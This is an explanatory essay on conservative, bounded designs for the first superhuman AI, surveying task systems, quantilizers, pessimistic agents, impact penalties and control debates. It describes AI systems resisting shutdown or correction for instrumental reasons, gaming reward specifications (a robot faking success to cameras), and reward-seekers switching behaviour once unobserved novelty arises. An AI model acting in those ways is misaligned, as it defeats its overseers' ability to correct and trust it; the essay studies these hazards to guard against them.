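# Conservative, bounded designs for the first superhuman AI system

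## What a bounded first system is and why it is proposed

A bounded system is an AI system whose designers deliberately limit its goals, how far ahead it plans, how much effort it spends, what side effects it may cause, which subjects it knows, or what it can do in the world. Since at least 2012, some researchers have argued that the first AI system far beyond human ability should be bounded. Some designs would have the system finish one limited task and stop, others would have it look only a step or so ahead, and others would give it no goals at all. All of them respond to the same problem in alignment, the work of giving an AI system goals that match what people want from it. No one can show that any alignment method is complete, so proponents want the first very capable system to remain safe despite some error in its goals.

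### One try

Engineers mostly make complicated things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that this method stops working once an AI system is able to kill everyone. People survive a weaker system's failure and learn from it, but if a system this capable has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct it. Its builders therefore have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try". He expects people would find out which ideas work if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he fears they will have only one try and a deadline. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

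The argument is strongest under a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too quick for anyone to find and correct errors along the way. The usual explanation for how this could happen is that AI would carry out AI research itself. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, developers already use their internal models across the whole organisation, including to build new models and to automate safety checks. The report leaves open how plausible an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is and how soon one could come, and lists both questions as research priorities.

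Slower progress would not remove the problem, according to a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* on the forum LessWrong. It argues that people can observe their failures on one side of the gap but "failure kills the observer" on the other, so builders must generalise from one side to the other however smoothly a system crosses. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that the comment defends, adds a reason to expect trouble. An AI's mind is likely to change as it becomes more capable, so builders can apply lessons from the weaker mind to the stronger one only by relying on an untested theory of how such minds change.

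Critics answer that the first general systems will be too weak to overpower humanity, and that developers will have aligned many of them before a dangerous one exists. A review of the book in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled. The critics have a point, since repeated practice should improve the theory of alignment. But aligning the first dangerous system would still mean relying on that theory in conditions where nobody has tested it.

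Current evidence cannot settle the matter. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", but that alignment was still unsolved. His colleague Jan Leike, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman. Both think the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than people.

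### Agents, goals and a cup of coffee

Most of the worry concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions in order to bring about outcomes. Agency is a matter of degree. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide it into three components. Affordances are the actions open to the system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A system has goal-directedness if it favours one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program has it, because it favours winning. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities does not, though one that puts double weight on a single class does. Bengio and colleagues hold that a dangerous loss of control requires all three components, so removing any one should prevent most forms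 of it. If they are right, the designer of a bounded system can reduce the risk by limiting any of the three.

Goals are dangerous in a capable system largely because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If its goal is to make it as certain as possible that its owner gets coffee, then staying switched on serves that goal, even though the goal doesn't mention survival. So do spare money, a reliable supplier and a locked door between the robot and anyone who might interfere. A robot that fetched newspapers would have the same reasons to stay on and secure these things.

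A weak robot with this goal is at worst a nuisance, but a vastly more capable one can find and remove sources of failure that its owner never thought of. Since certainty is never complete, there is always another to remove. The owner made only a tiny error in the goal, specifying "as certain as possible" instead of "probably, this morning". Bengio and colleagues argue that, in general, a small ambiguity in an instruction is magnified as a system puts more computing power into its plans. They add that a correct instruction does not fully protect against this, because a system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing.

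Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to test how far the coffee argument generalises. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. From each position *t* the agent can reach a set *L*(*t*) of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and it picks the one with the highest expected utility. He treats the agent's goal as unknown by drawing its utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, its best lottery is at least as good, and Tarsney shows that a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If power means having more lotteries within reach, power is in this sense a convergent goal.

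The prediction fails, however, for the many pairs of positions that do not nest like this. The choice in Tarsney's proof can be illustrated with four outcomes. Under the first option, the agent rules out one outcome and gets an equal chance of the other three. Under the second, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each. An agent content with all but one outcome has a probability of 1 of getting an outcome it wants under the first option and 5/6 under the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that wants only one outcome has probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second. Ranking the two options by power therefore cannot predict the choice of an agent whose goal is unknown.

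The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict a great deal about these agents, but rather little about agents whose rivals keep them in check and make grabbing power risky. This is worrying for a first system far ahead of everyone else, but it is also a reason to restrict that system, since limiting its reach enough would take it out of the situation in which the theory predicts most.

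Two recent papers question whether agents will seek power just because it is useful to them. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree is much stronger than the claim that they will sometimes pursue it. Most people seek money, but most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent usually has several final goals, and that survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set. Both objections are logically sound, so catastrophe cannot be derived from instrumental convergence alone. They are less reassuring when there is only one chance to get the first system right. Tarsney, who does not endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

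### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The best-known vocabulary for restricted systems comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group's summary of the book, describes three of his types of system. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle that already outperforms any person at arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

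The fourth type, the tool, is a system without goal-directed behaviour. It owes much of its prominence to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who in 2012 accused Yudkowsky's institute of neglecting it. His essay, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts in part, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. As *Superintelligence 16* quotes him, tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool displays the calculation while an agent executes the action. He thought programmers could keep calculation and execution separate in most or all modern software, and that a very capable system in "tool mode" would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

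These types overlap. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be an agent that its builders confine to answering questions, in which case it could choose its answers for their effects. The difference between genies and sovereigns is also small. Bostrom notes that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in the approach to control but hardly at all in what they could eventually do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their own non-agentic design, the Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that an answer is true, could also be turned into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next, carry out each answer, and feed back the results.

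### What each restriction limits

Because the types run together, it is more useful to sort the proposals by what the designer limits.

| What the designer limits | Usual name | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Task system | A system that designs one vaccine, hands over the design and stops |
| The horizon | Myopia | A trading program that scores each order on that day's result alone |
| The effort | Mild optimisation | A route planner that accepts the first route under forty minutes |
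| The side effects | Low impact | A cleaning robot that loses points for whatever it moves or breaks besides the dirt |
| The domain | Narrow system | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else |
| The power to act | Confinement, or sandboxing | A model that proposes a chemical synthesis but has no laboratory and no internet access |

Non-agentic systems are the extreme case of the first row, since their designers remove the goal altogether. They usually belong in the last row as well. A Scientist AI, for example, can only output probabilities.

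Other classifications divide the subject differently. The Singapore contributors use autonomy, generality and intelligence, and consider a system hardest to control when it is high in all three. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but so little generality that they see the risk of losing control of it as negligible. They also warn that current methods for keeping dangerous abilities out of a system are not always reliable or competitive. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is closer to engineering practice and lists limits that a developer might cite as evidence of safety, including limits on physical actuation, network and data access, tools, knowledge and persistent goals. Most of these subdivide the last row of the table.

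The rows differ in what they limit. Confinement and narrow knowledge restrict what a system can do, whatever its aims. A short horizon or a penalty on side effects restricts the aims themselves, so it works only if training instils it. For this reason, *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) calls low impact a hybrid of limitation and alignment. Using such limits requires solving part of the alignment problem, though perhaps an easier part. Yudkowsky prefers limits that make a dangerous search unnecessary, arguing that it is better for a system never to search for a drastic plan than for its builders to rely on that search returning a harmless one. He also cautions that limits are hard to impose on a general system, because it has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes that a designer could set to different strengths.

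### The bet

Every proposal in the table depends on the bet that a restricted system can be safe while imperfectly aligned and still be useful enough to matter. A bounded system's goals need to hold up only across the few things it can or will do, whereas an unrestricted agent's goals must hold up in nearly every situation it could bring about. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the bet "architectural" for the Scientist AI, because the design would direct growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

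Building something that is merely safe is easy. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which will not stop anyone else from building something dangerous six months later. He would settle for far less than full alignment, accepting a system that did some decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His minimality principle, that the first such system should rely on the least dangerous abilities that suffice, is an attempt to find the narrow range of designs between the sponge and the unrestricted agent. The two sides disagree about whether that range exists.

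They disagree on four questions. Does a restriction last as the system grows more capable, especially if the system can modify itself or build its successor? Do several restrictions imposed together fail independently, or can one shared cause defeat them all? Can a bounded design compete with less restricted rivals, given the economic and practical pressure towards autonomy that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes? The last question concerns the period of acute risk, during which someone could build an uncontrolled superhuman AI and nothing reliably prevents it. If ending that period takes a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to change the whole situation, can so limited a system do enough to end it?

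## The case for a system that does one limited task

Yudkowsky proposes the task system as a middle ground between the sponge and the unrestricted agent. It carries out orders of limited scope and can finish each one with limited effort. Bostrom's genie is much the same. Much of the thinking behind the task system appeared around 2016 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the alignment articles.

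Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives four reasons why a task system might be safer than a sovereign. The system can ask its user questions before and during a task. Each task has an end. A limited task needs only limited power, so the builders can withhold abilities it doesn't require. And describing one valuable task and a safe way to do it may be simpler than describing everything people value. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, draws the same lesson from safety-critical software, where engineers reduce accidents by starting with limited goals rather than trying to solve all of morality first.

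Asking helps only if the system notices that it has something to ask. Suppose its builders want it to recognise camouflaged tanks, but all their photographs of tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy ones. "Camouflaged tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" fit the examples equally well, and the last is the simplest. A system that settles on the simplest concept has no reason to ask. OpenAI (2025) prescribes a version of asking in its written rules for current models, which should identify actions that depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions.

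Holding back abilities is also harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky points out that, because of instrumental convergence, the incentive to acquire more abilities would appear throughout the system, and the builders would have to remove it everywhere.

Even a simple task is hard to specify. Yudkowsky's example, in the abstract of a 2016 Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, is getting an arbitrarily smart system to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. Arbital's example is to just paint all the cars on Earth pink, and most of the difficulty is in getting the system to do only that. It must not paint everything else in case some of it counts as a car. It must not use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper, run over people in the way, or release self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is pink. It should ask before it develops new technology or takes on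 new resources. Its abort button must stop both the system and any machines it has built.

These conditions weaken the claim that a task is simpler to describe than human values. The order covers only cars and paint, but carrying it out acceptably means respecting many other things people care about. Proponents hope a general rule against large side effects can protect most of them.

In the comments on the Arbital article, one participant doubts that these conditions need a special theory, because people would reject plans with huge side effects and the system would learn from the rejections. The reply is that a simple system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems resemble its training problems. The discussion includes an example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team trained a robot to put a block into a slot and to recognise success. The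 robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem. Language models have since picked up a great deal of common sense from human text, which supports the case for learning. But a person could easily see the robot's mistake, whereas it would be hard to see a mistake in a plan too complicated for anyone to follow.

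### The least dangerous plan

In *Minimality principle* (2017), Yudkowsky proposes a rule for choosing the first system's task. He assumes that each small increase in an AI system's power brings a small increase in danger. The first system should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the systems after it from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by how much thinking it requires of the system, not by how drastic it looks.

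By Yudkowsky's rule, a plan to design a machine that makes building AI impossible could be safer than a plan to persuade every government to stop building it. A system that could persuade every government would need detailed models of how people think and great skill in influencing them, and it could use both on its operators. Designing the machine might require little beyond a knowledge of materials, though that plan looks more alarming because it involves building something.

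He applies the rule inside the system too. In his view, searching for ways to reach a goal "from across every possible domain" is dangerous, even if sometimes necessary. He would limit routine work to searches within one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit them and check the results before the system continued. But operators can limit a kind of thinking only if they can recognise it when it happens, and with large neural networks they often can't.

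### The broomstick

The standard example of a limited goal going wrong comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In the slides for his Stanford talk, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility function, a score it tries to maximize, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds a deadline of 1 pm and counts the cauldron as full at 90% or more. The goal looks limited in every respect, since it concerns one cauldron and one morning, and a few buckets of water will earn the top score.

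Like Russell's coffee robot, however, the broom can never be certain that it has succeeded. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. Soares adds that the cauldron might have a leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. So the broom maximises its expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the cauldron is full, the expected utility is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*. The figures below are illustrative.

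| What the broom does | Probability of a full cauldron | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours until the cauldron looks full | 99% | 0.99 | |
| Adds more buckets in case it misjudged the level | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Keeps pouring in case there is a leak | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Builds more brooms to pour and to check | 99.999% | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero, and the broom loses no points for using water or time, or for what it does to the workshop. It can therefore always raise its score by doing more, up to the limit of its abilities.

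Yudkowsky contrasts the broom's score with the one the person has in mind, which includes −10 for a flooded workshop, −1000 for somebody's death "and a whole lot more". Suppose the extra buckets that raise the probability of success from 99% to 99.9% also bring a 5% risk of a flood. They raise the broom's expected score by 0.009 but lower the person's by 0.491, because the flood risk subtracts 0.5. Giving the broom the person's whole score would fix this, but a task system is meant to avoid the need to write that score out.

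The other remedy is to change how the broom chooses. Arbital's version accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Filling the cauldron once, at 99%, passes the test, and no plan counts as better than an acceptable one, so the broom has no reason to go on and the task looks limited. But the threshold removes the reason to go to extremes without forbidding them. Flooding the workshop also passes, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron by 1 pm and destroys the world afterwards. Building a second broom with no threshold might pass too. To close these gaps, proponents look to penalties on side effects and to milder ways of searching, such as quantilizers, which pick at random among the better plans instead of taking the best.

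A threshold of this kind doesn't determine whether the system needs permission for each step. A commenter on the Arbital article complains that people who hear "task AI" imagine a system without autonomy, when the proposal is for an agent that may act on its own but settles for a good enough result.

### Limits at every level

Giving a system a limited overall goal is not enough if its parts have unlimited goals. Arbital and Soares both give the example of a process that makes memory use as efficient as possible. Such a process rarely has a reason to stop, since there is nearly always a little more efficiency to gain. Soares argues that if the builders don't understand the system well enough to find such processes, it may not matter how safe the overall goal is.

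The most detailed account of what the inner limits would involve is in a work of fiction. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* identifies it as Yudkowsky's *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, a story in which one world has planned how it would build a limited AI in an emergency. A forum post, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces the plan. (Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.)

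The plan describes the system's inner limits in programming terms. The system should contain only "for" loops, which normally repeat a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which repeat until some condition holds and so may never stop. If it needs examples of a category, it lists ten rather than trying to list them all. If it needs a strategy, it thinks until it finds one or five minutes have passed. It considers a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron as good as a 99.99% chance.

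In such a system, every search stops at the first adequate solution, except in small formal problems that the designers knew completely in advance. This is because a system that optimises for a few of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others, a point of Stuart Russell's that Yudkowsky quotes in his slides. A harder search pushes the neglected variables to greater extremes.

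Other rules limit what the system considers. It ignores possibilities less likely than about one in a million, because otherwise a tiny chance of an enormous loss could dominate all its plans. If one of these possibilities still seems to matter to the decision, the system stops and reports an error. It learns only what the task requires and works in one domain at a time. A separate component answers yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year. It may look further ahead than the planner, but its answers never feed into the planner's search, because a planner that could use them would learn to produce plans that pass the check.

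There is no known method for building a system that meets this specification. Developers write the loops in ordinary programs, but a neural network's reasoning comes from training, so they don't write the loops inside it. They can cap the time or computing power a model uses, but a cap doesn't make the model inclined to stop on its own. Training that rewards ever higher scores encourages it to keep going.

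### Questions, known algorithms and closed minds

Yudkowsky's circle distinguished three subtypes of task system. One, Bostrom's oracle, counts as a task system because each answer completes a small task. But if the oracle is an agent, its builders must still give it goals that leave it no incentive to escape its confinement or steer the people who question it.

Another bounded design is a system whose builders understand its algorithms and which doesn't extensively modify itself. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, its strength might come from scale, for example by running something like deep learning on a very large computer cluster while people continuously watch what it is working on. Many problems become simpler if the system doesn't change much after people examine it.

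Deciding not to build a self-improving system does not guarantee that the system will stay within its original abilities. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they made calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic better than their brains allow. A system that would prefer to think differently from the way it does has the same reason to make itself tools.

A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that self-modification is a separate problem, because AI tools already help to design AI and refusing their help would work only if the world coordinated well. The reply is that this kind of system matters if a careful organisation with ample resources can give up the gains from AI-designed AI and still stay ahead of a smaller rival. The Singapore contributors describe companies using their internal models to build new ones, which suggests that developers are not giving up those gains.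 The word "known" also only partly fits today's models, because their builders know the training algorithm exactly but understand only part of what the trained network does.

The remaining subtype understands materials and machines but models minds only in some crude, approved way. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* names it after the behaviourists, psychologists such as B. F. Skinner who avoided talk of inner mental life. Such a system should be worse at manipulating its programmers and less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation could suffer. It wouldn't reason about what distant superintelligences might want from it, and it would find it somewhat harder to improve itself, because that requires understanding its own mind.

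In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant add that a system's work is easier to check when the system knows little about people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and reviewers like the design. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and little about people, the reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If it also has an accurate model of what reviewers approve of, the design may suit them more than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the marks become a worse measure of what the student knows. They also worry that a few bugs could turn a program that knows people well into one that uses that knowledge against them.

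Arbital calls the restriction "very severe", partly because a system that can't understand minds can't help much with alignment. A commenter there would find it shocking if developers accepted so large a loss of ability, and adds that a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must already have something deeply wrong with it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, and that nobody knows how to turn a vague human request into an exact specification without modelling the person making the request. Supervision is also a problem, because people who correct a system's reasoning teach it about themselves. Of the three subtypes, this one is furthest from how companies now build AI, because the leading language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

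### Who gives the orders

A task system does what its operators tell it to, which proponents admit is dangerous. *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the operators' temptation to use it for ends that everyone else would think bad, such as "declaring themselves God-Emperors". They face this temptation with every order for as long as they have the system, whereas the builders of a sovereign, an AI that nobody commands, face it mainly while building it. This is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting people eventually to build a sovereign that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, though he considers that far too difficult for a first system.

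Outside oversight may only move the temptation to the overseers. Yudkowsky argues that the system should need the agreement of both the programmers and the overseers before it carries out a task, and that this requirement must hold in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it answered only to them, the programmers' veto would offer little protection. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* therefore requires the people in command to have a credible commitment to the common good.

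In 2017, Soares thought the question of who controls the AI could wait, because even well-meaning people did not yet know how to get good results from a general system. That is a sensible order for research, but the temptation to misuse the AI begins as soon as the research succeeds, so safeguards must be in place by then.

A more recent proposal would make those arrangements matter even more. Max Harms, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, argues that a system with a main goal such as curing cancer will acquire reasons to resist correction, because correction might interfere with finding the cure. He would train a system whose only goal is to be corrigible, so that it would cure cancer only because the people in charge asked it to. This would remove the conflict between doing the task and accepting shutdown, but the system's behavior would then depend almost entirely on its operators' intentions.

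Yudkowsky also advises against starting with task systems when thinking about alignment, even though he expects sovereigns to be too hard to build. People notice many of the important problems only when they imagine an unrestricted system. He recommends listing every problem that a sovereign raises, and only then checking which ones a particular task design makes easier. Someone who starts with the task is likely to dismiss problems too soon. Open-ended effort, for instance, doesn't look like a problem for a broom with one cauldron to fill by 1 pm.

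## The case for limiting effort and side effects

Mild optimisation and low-impact designs are two ways to stop a system like the broom from going to extremes without having to list everything that people care about. Under mild optimisation, a system pursues its goal well enough and then stops, instead of searching for the best possible result. A low-impact design lets the system search for the best result but penalises it for the changes it makes along the way. Mild optimisation works the same way whatever the goal is, and Yudkowsky considers it a very general kind of limitation. However, a mild optimiser may still carelessly cause a disaster, whereas a low-impact system should try to avoid one.

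### Drawing at random from the better actions

The best-understood mild optimiser is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while a researcher at MIRI. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, uses the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it crashes the market. A maximiser would take the trade with the highest expected profit, which could easily be one that profits by wrecking the market.

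A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which is a set of possible actions, each with the probability that a trusted source would choose it. For the trading system, the source could be careful human traders. The quantilizer ranks their possible trades by expected profit, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one of them at random. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of the traders' possible trades. With *q* = 1 it imitates the traders, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over any trade they might conceivably make.

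Taylor's safety argument is short. Keeping only the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*, and the probability of everything else falls to 0. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

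Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million of the traders' trades would crash the market. With *q* = 1/1000, the system's probability of causing a crash is at most 1000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. The probability reaches that limit only if every crash-causing trade ranks in the top thousandth by profit.

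The derivation doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought of. The broom's 0.95 threshold gave no such protection, because nothing limited how often the broom would choose to flood the workshop. No other rule with the same protection earns a higher score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that if a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted source does, all the hidden harm might lie in that one action, which would break the bound. The highest-scoring strategy within this limit therefore puts as much probability as allowed on the top-scoring actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

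A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction is high by ordinary standards, though far lower than the risk Yudkowsky would accept. But that figure applies only to a single decision. If a system quantilizes each of *n* choices separately, and the harm comes from one particular series of actions, the risk can be multiplied by 1/*q* at every step, for a total factor of up to (1/*q*)ⁿ.

Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share a minute, its trusted distribution is a coin toss, and one particular series of twenty trades would set off a crash. Twenty coin tosses would produce that series about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). A system with *q* = 1/2 takes the better-ranked of the two trades each minute. If that is always the next trade in the series, the crash is certain, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss.

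The system could instead quantilize the whole series at once. The factor would then stay at 1/*q* however long the series, but the system would have to rank complete plans, and a safe plan may need to respond to events that no one can list beforehand. Quantilizing each step also keeps the factor at 1/*q* if harms simply add up from step to step, as they may often do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* relies on an assumption of this kind to extend the method to many-step problems, and finds that computing the policy is not essentially harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption fails for the twenty trades, and a system able to plan far ahead would have many more ways to violate it.

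The bound also depends on what the score leaves out. Carey splits the true reward into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part. If the hidden part is only ever a loss, and averages a loss of *k* in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its written score minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy can guarantee more. If the hidden part can be a gain or a loss of any size, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only pure imitation has one. People's ordinary actions may have enormous good and bad consequences that roughly cancel, and a system that favours some of those actions could keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones.

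Carey tried the method in three games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated walker earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, where the designer wanted a high score without tricks, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car that was supposed to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers, trained on between 380 and 3,835 recorded games, beat the ordinary agent in all three. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in the walking game, but quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game of the three where the theory gives a guarantee.

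### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything a careful person might do, so developers would have to train a model to imitate people and treat that model as the trusted distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that relying on an imitation undermines the protection. They study a close relative of quantilizing that developers already use on language models, in which a model is trained for reward but penalised for drifting from a base model that only predicts text. The drift is measured by KL divergence, which is roughly the amount of evidence an observer would gather that the actions came from the new model and not from the base model.

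A good imitator remains uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1000 may take that action every time. The quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1,000 times the imitator's, but it may be more than 1,000 times the humans'.

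Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger version for an idealised imitator that weighs every possible program for human behaviour and favours short ones. Each program that fits the data has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then pursues the reward by any means, so the data can't distinguish the two. If the second program is longer by Δ bits, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A reward-seeking system can therefore wait for something new to happen and then switch to nearly unrestricted pursuit of its reward without drifting far from the imitator. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened, which takes extraordinarily long. Cohen and colleagues compare this problem with that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from even enormous datasets.

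They also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a penalty for drifting from its base version. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained system exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the failure in full.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't rule out. This replaces the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The proposal works in theory, but nobody has a practical version to test.

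### Acting on the worst plausible world

The idea of asking for help appeared earlier, in a more general form, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper defines an agent that keeps a large collection of world models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. To make a decision, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever selected model is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

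Suppose a chemistry system can use a familiar procedure, which earns a reward of 0.6 in every model, or a new one. The system assigns 90% probability to a model that predicts a reward of 0.9 for the new procedure, and 8% to a model that predicts an explosion and a reward of 0. An ordinary agent chooses the new procedure, because its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent must also consider the second model, where the new procedure earns 0, so it uses the familiar one. At β = 0.85, it considers only the most probable model and chooses the new procedure.

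An agent like this explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

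"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking the mentor falls towards zero. Its main safety result is that, for any event in a chosen class, the designers can set the pessimism parameter β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the event never happens unless the mentor causes it first. The designers need not know which events to worry about, and the mentor need not recognise a dangerous plan as long as the mentor wouldn't carry one out by accident.

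The proofs assume that one of the agent's models is true, that its real rewards always stay above zero, and that it has unlimited computing power. Cohen and Hutter concede that the general version is intractable, but hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will make it practical. The guarantee applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, which is a harder problem for a first superhuman system. A new cure is unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented event would leave it to the mentor.

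### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty lets a system do new things but lowers its reward for side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. A robot that has to cross a room quickly will break a vase in its path, even though it could walk around it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette. A penalty subtracted from the task reward can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but too small to outweigh the value of the omelette.

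The designer must then decide how to measure change. If the penalty is for making the original situation unreachable, the robot receives the full penalty for the first broken vase and no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder the robot has made each one to reach. Breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty.

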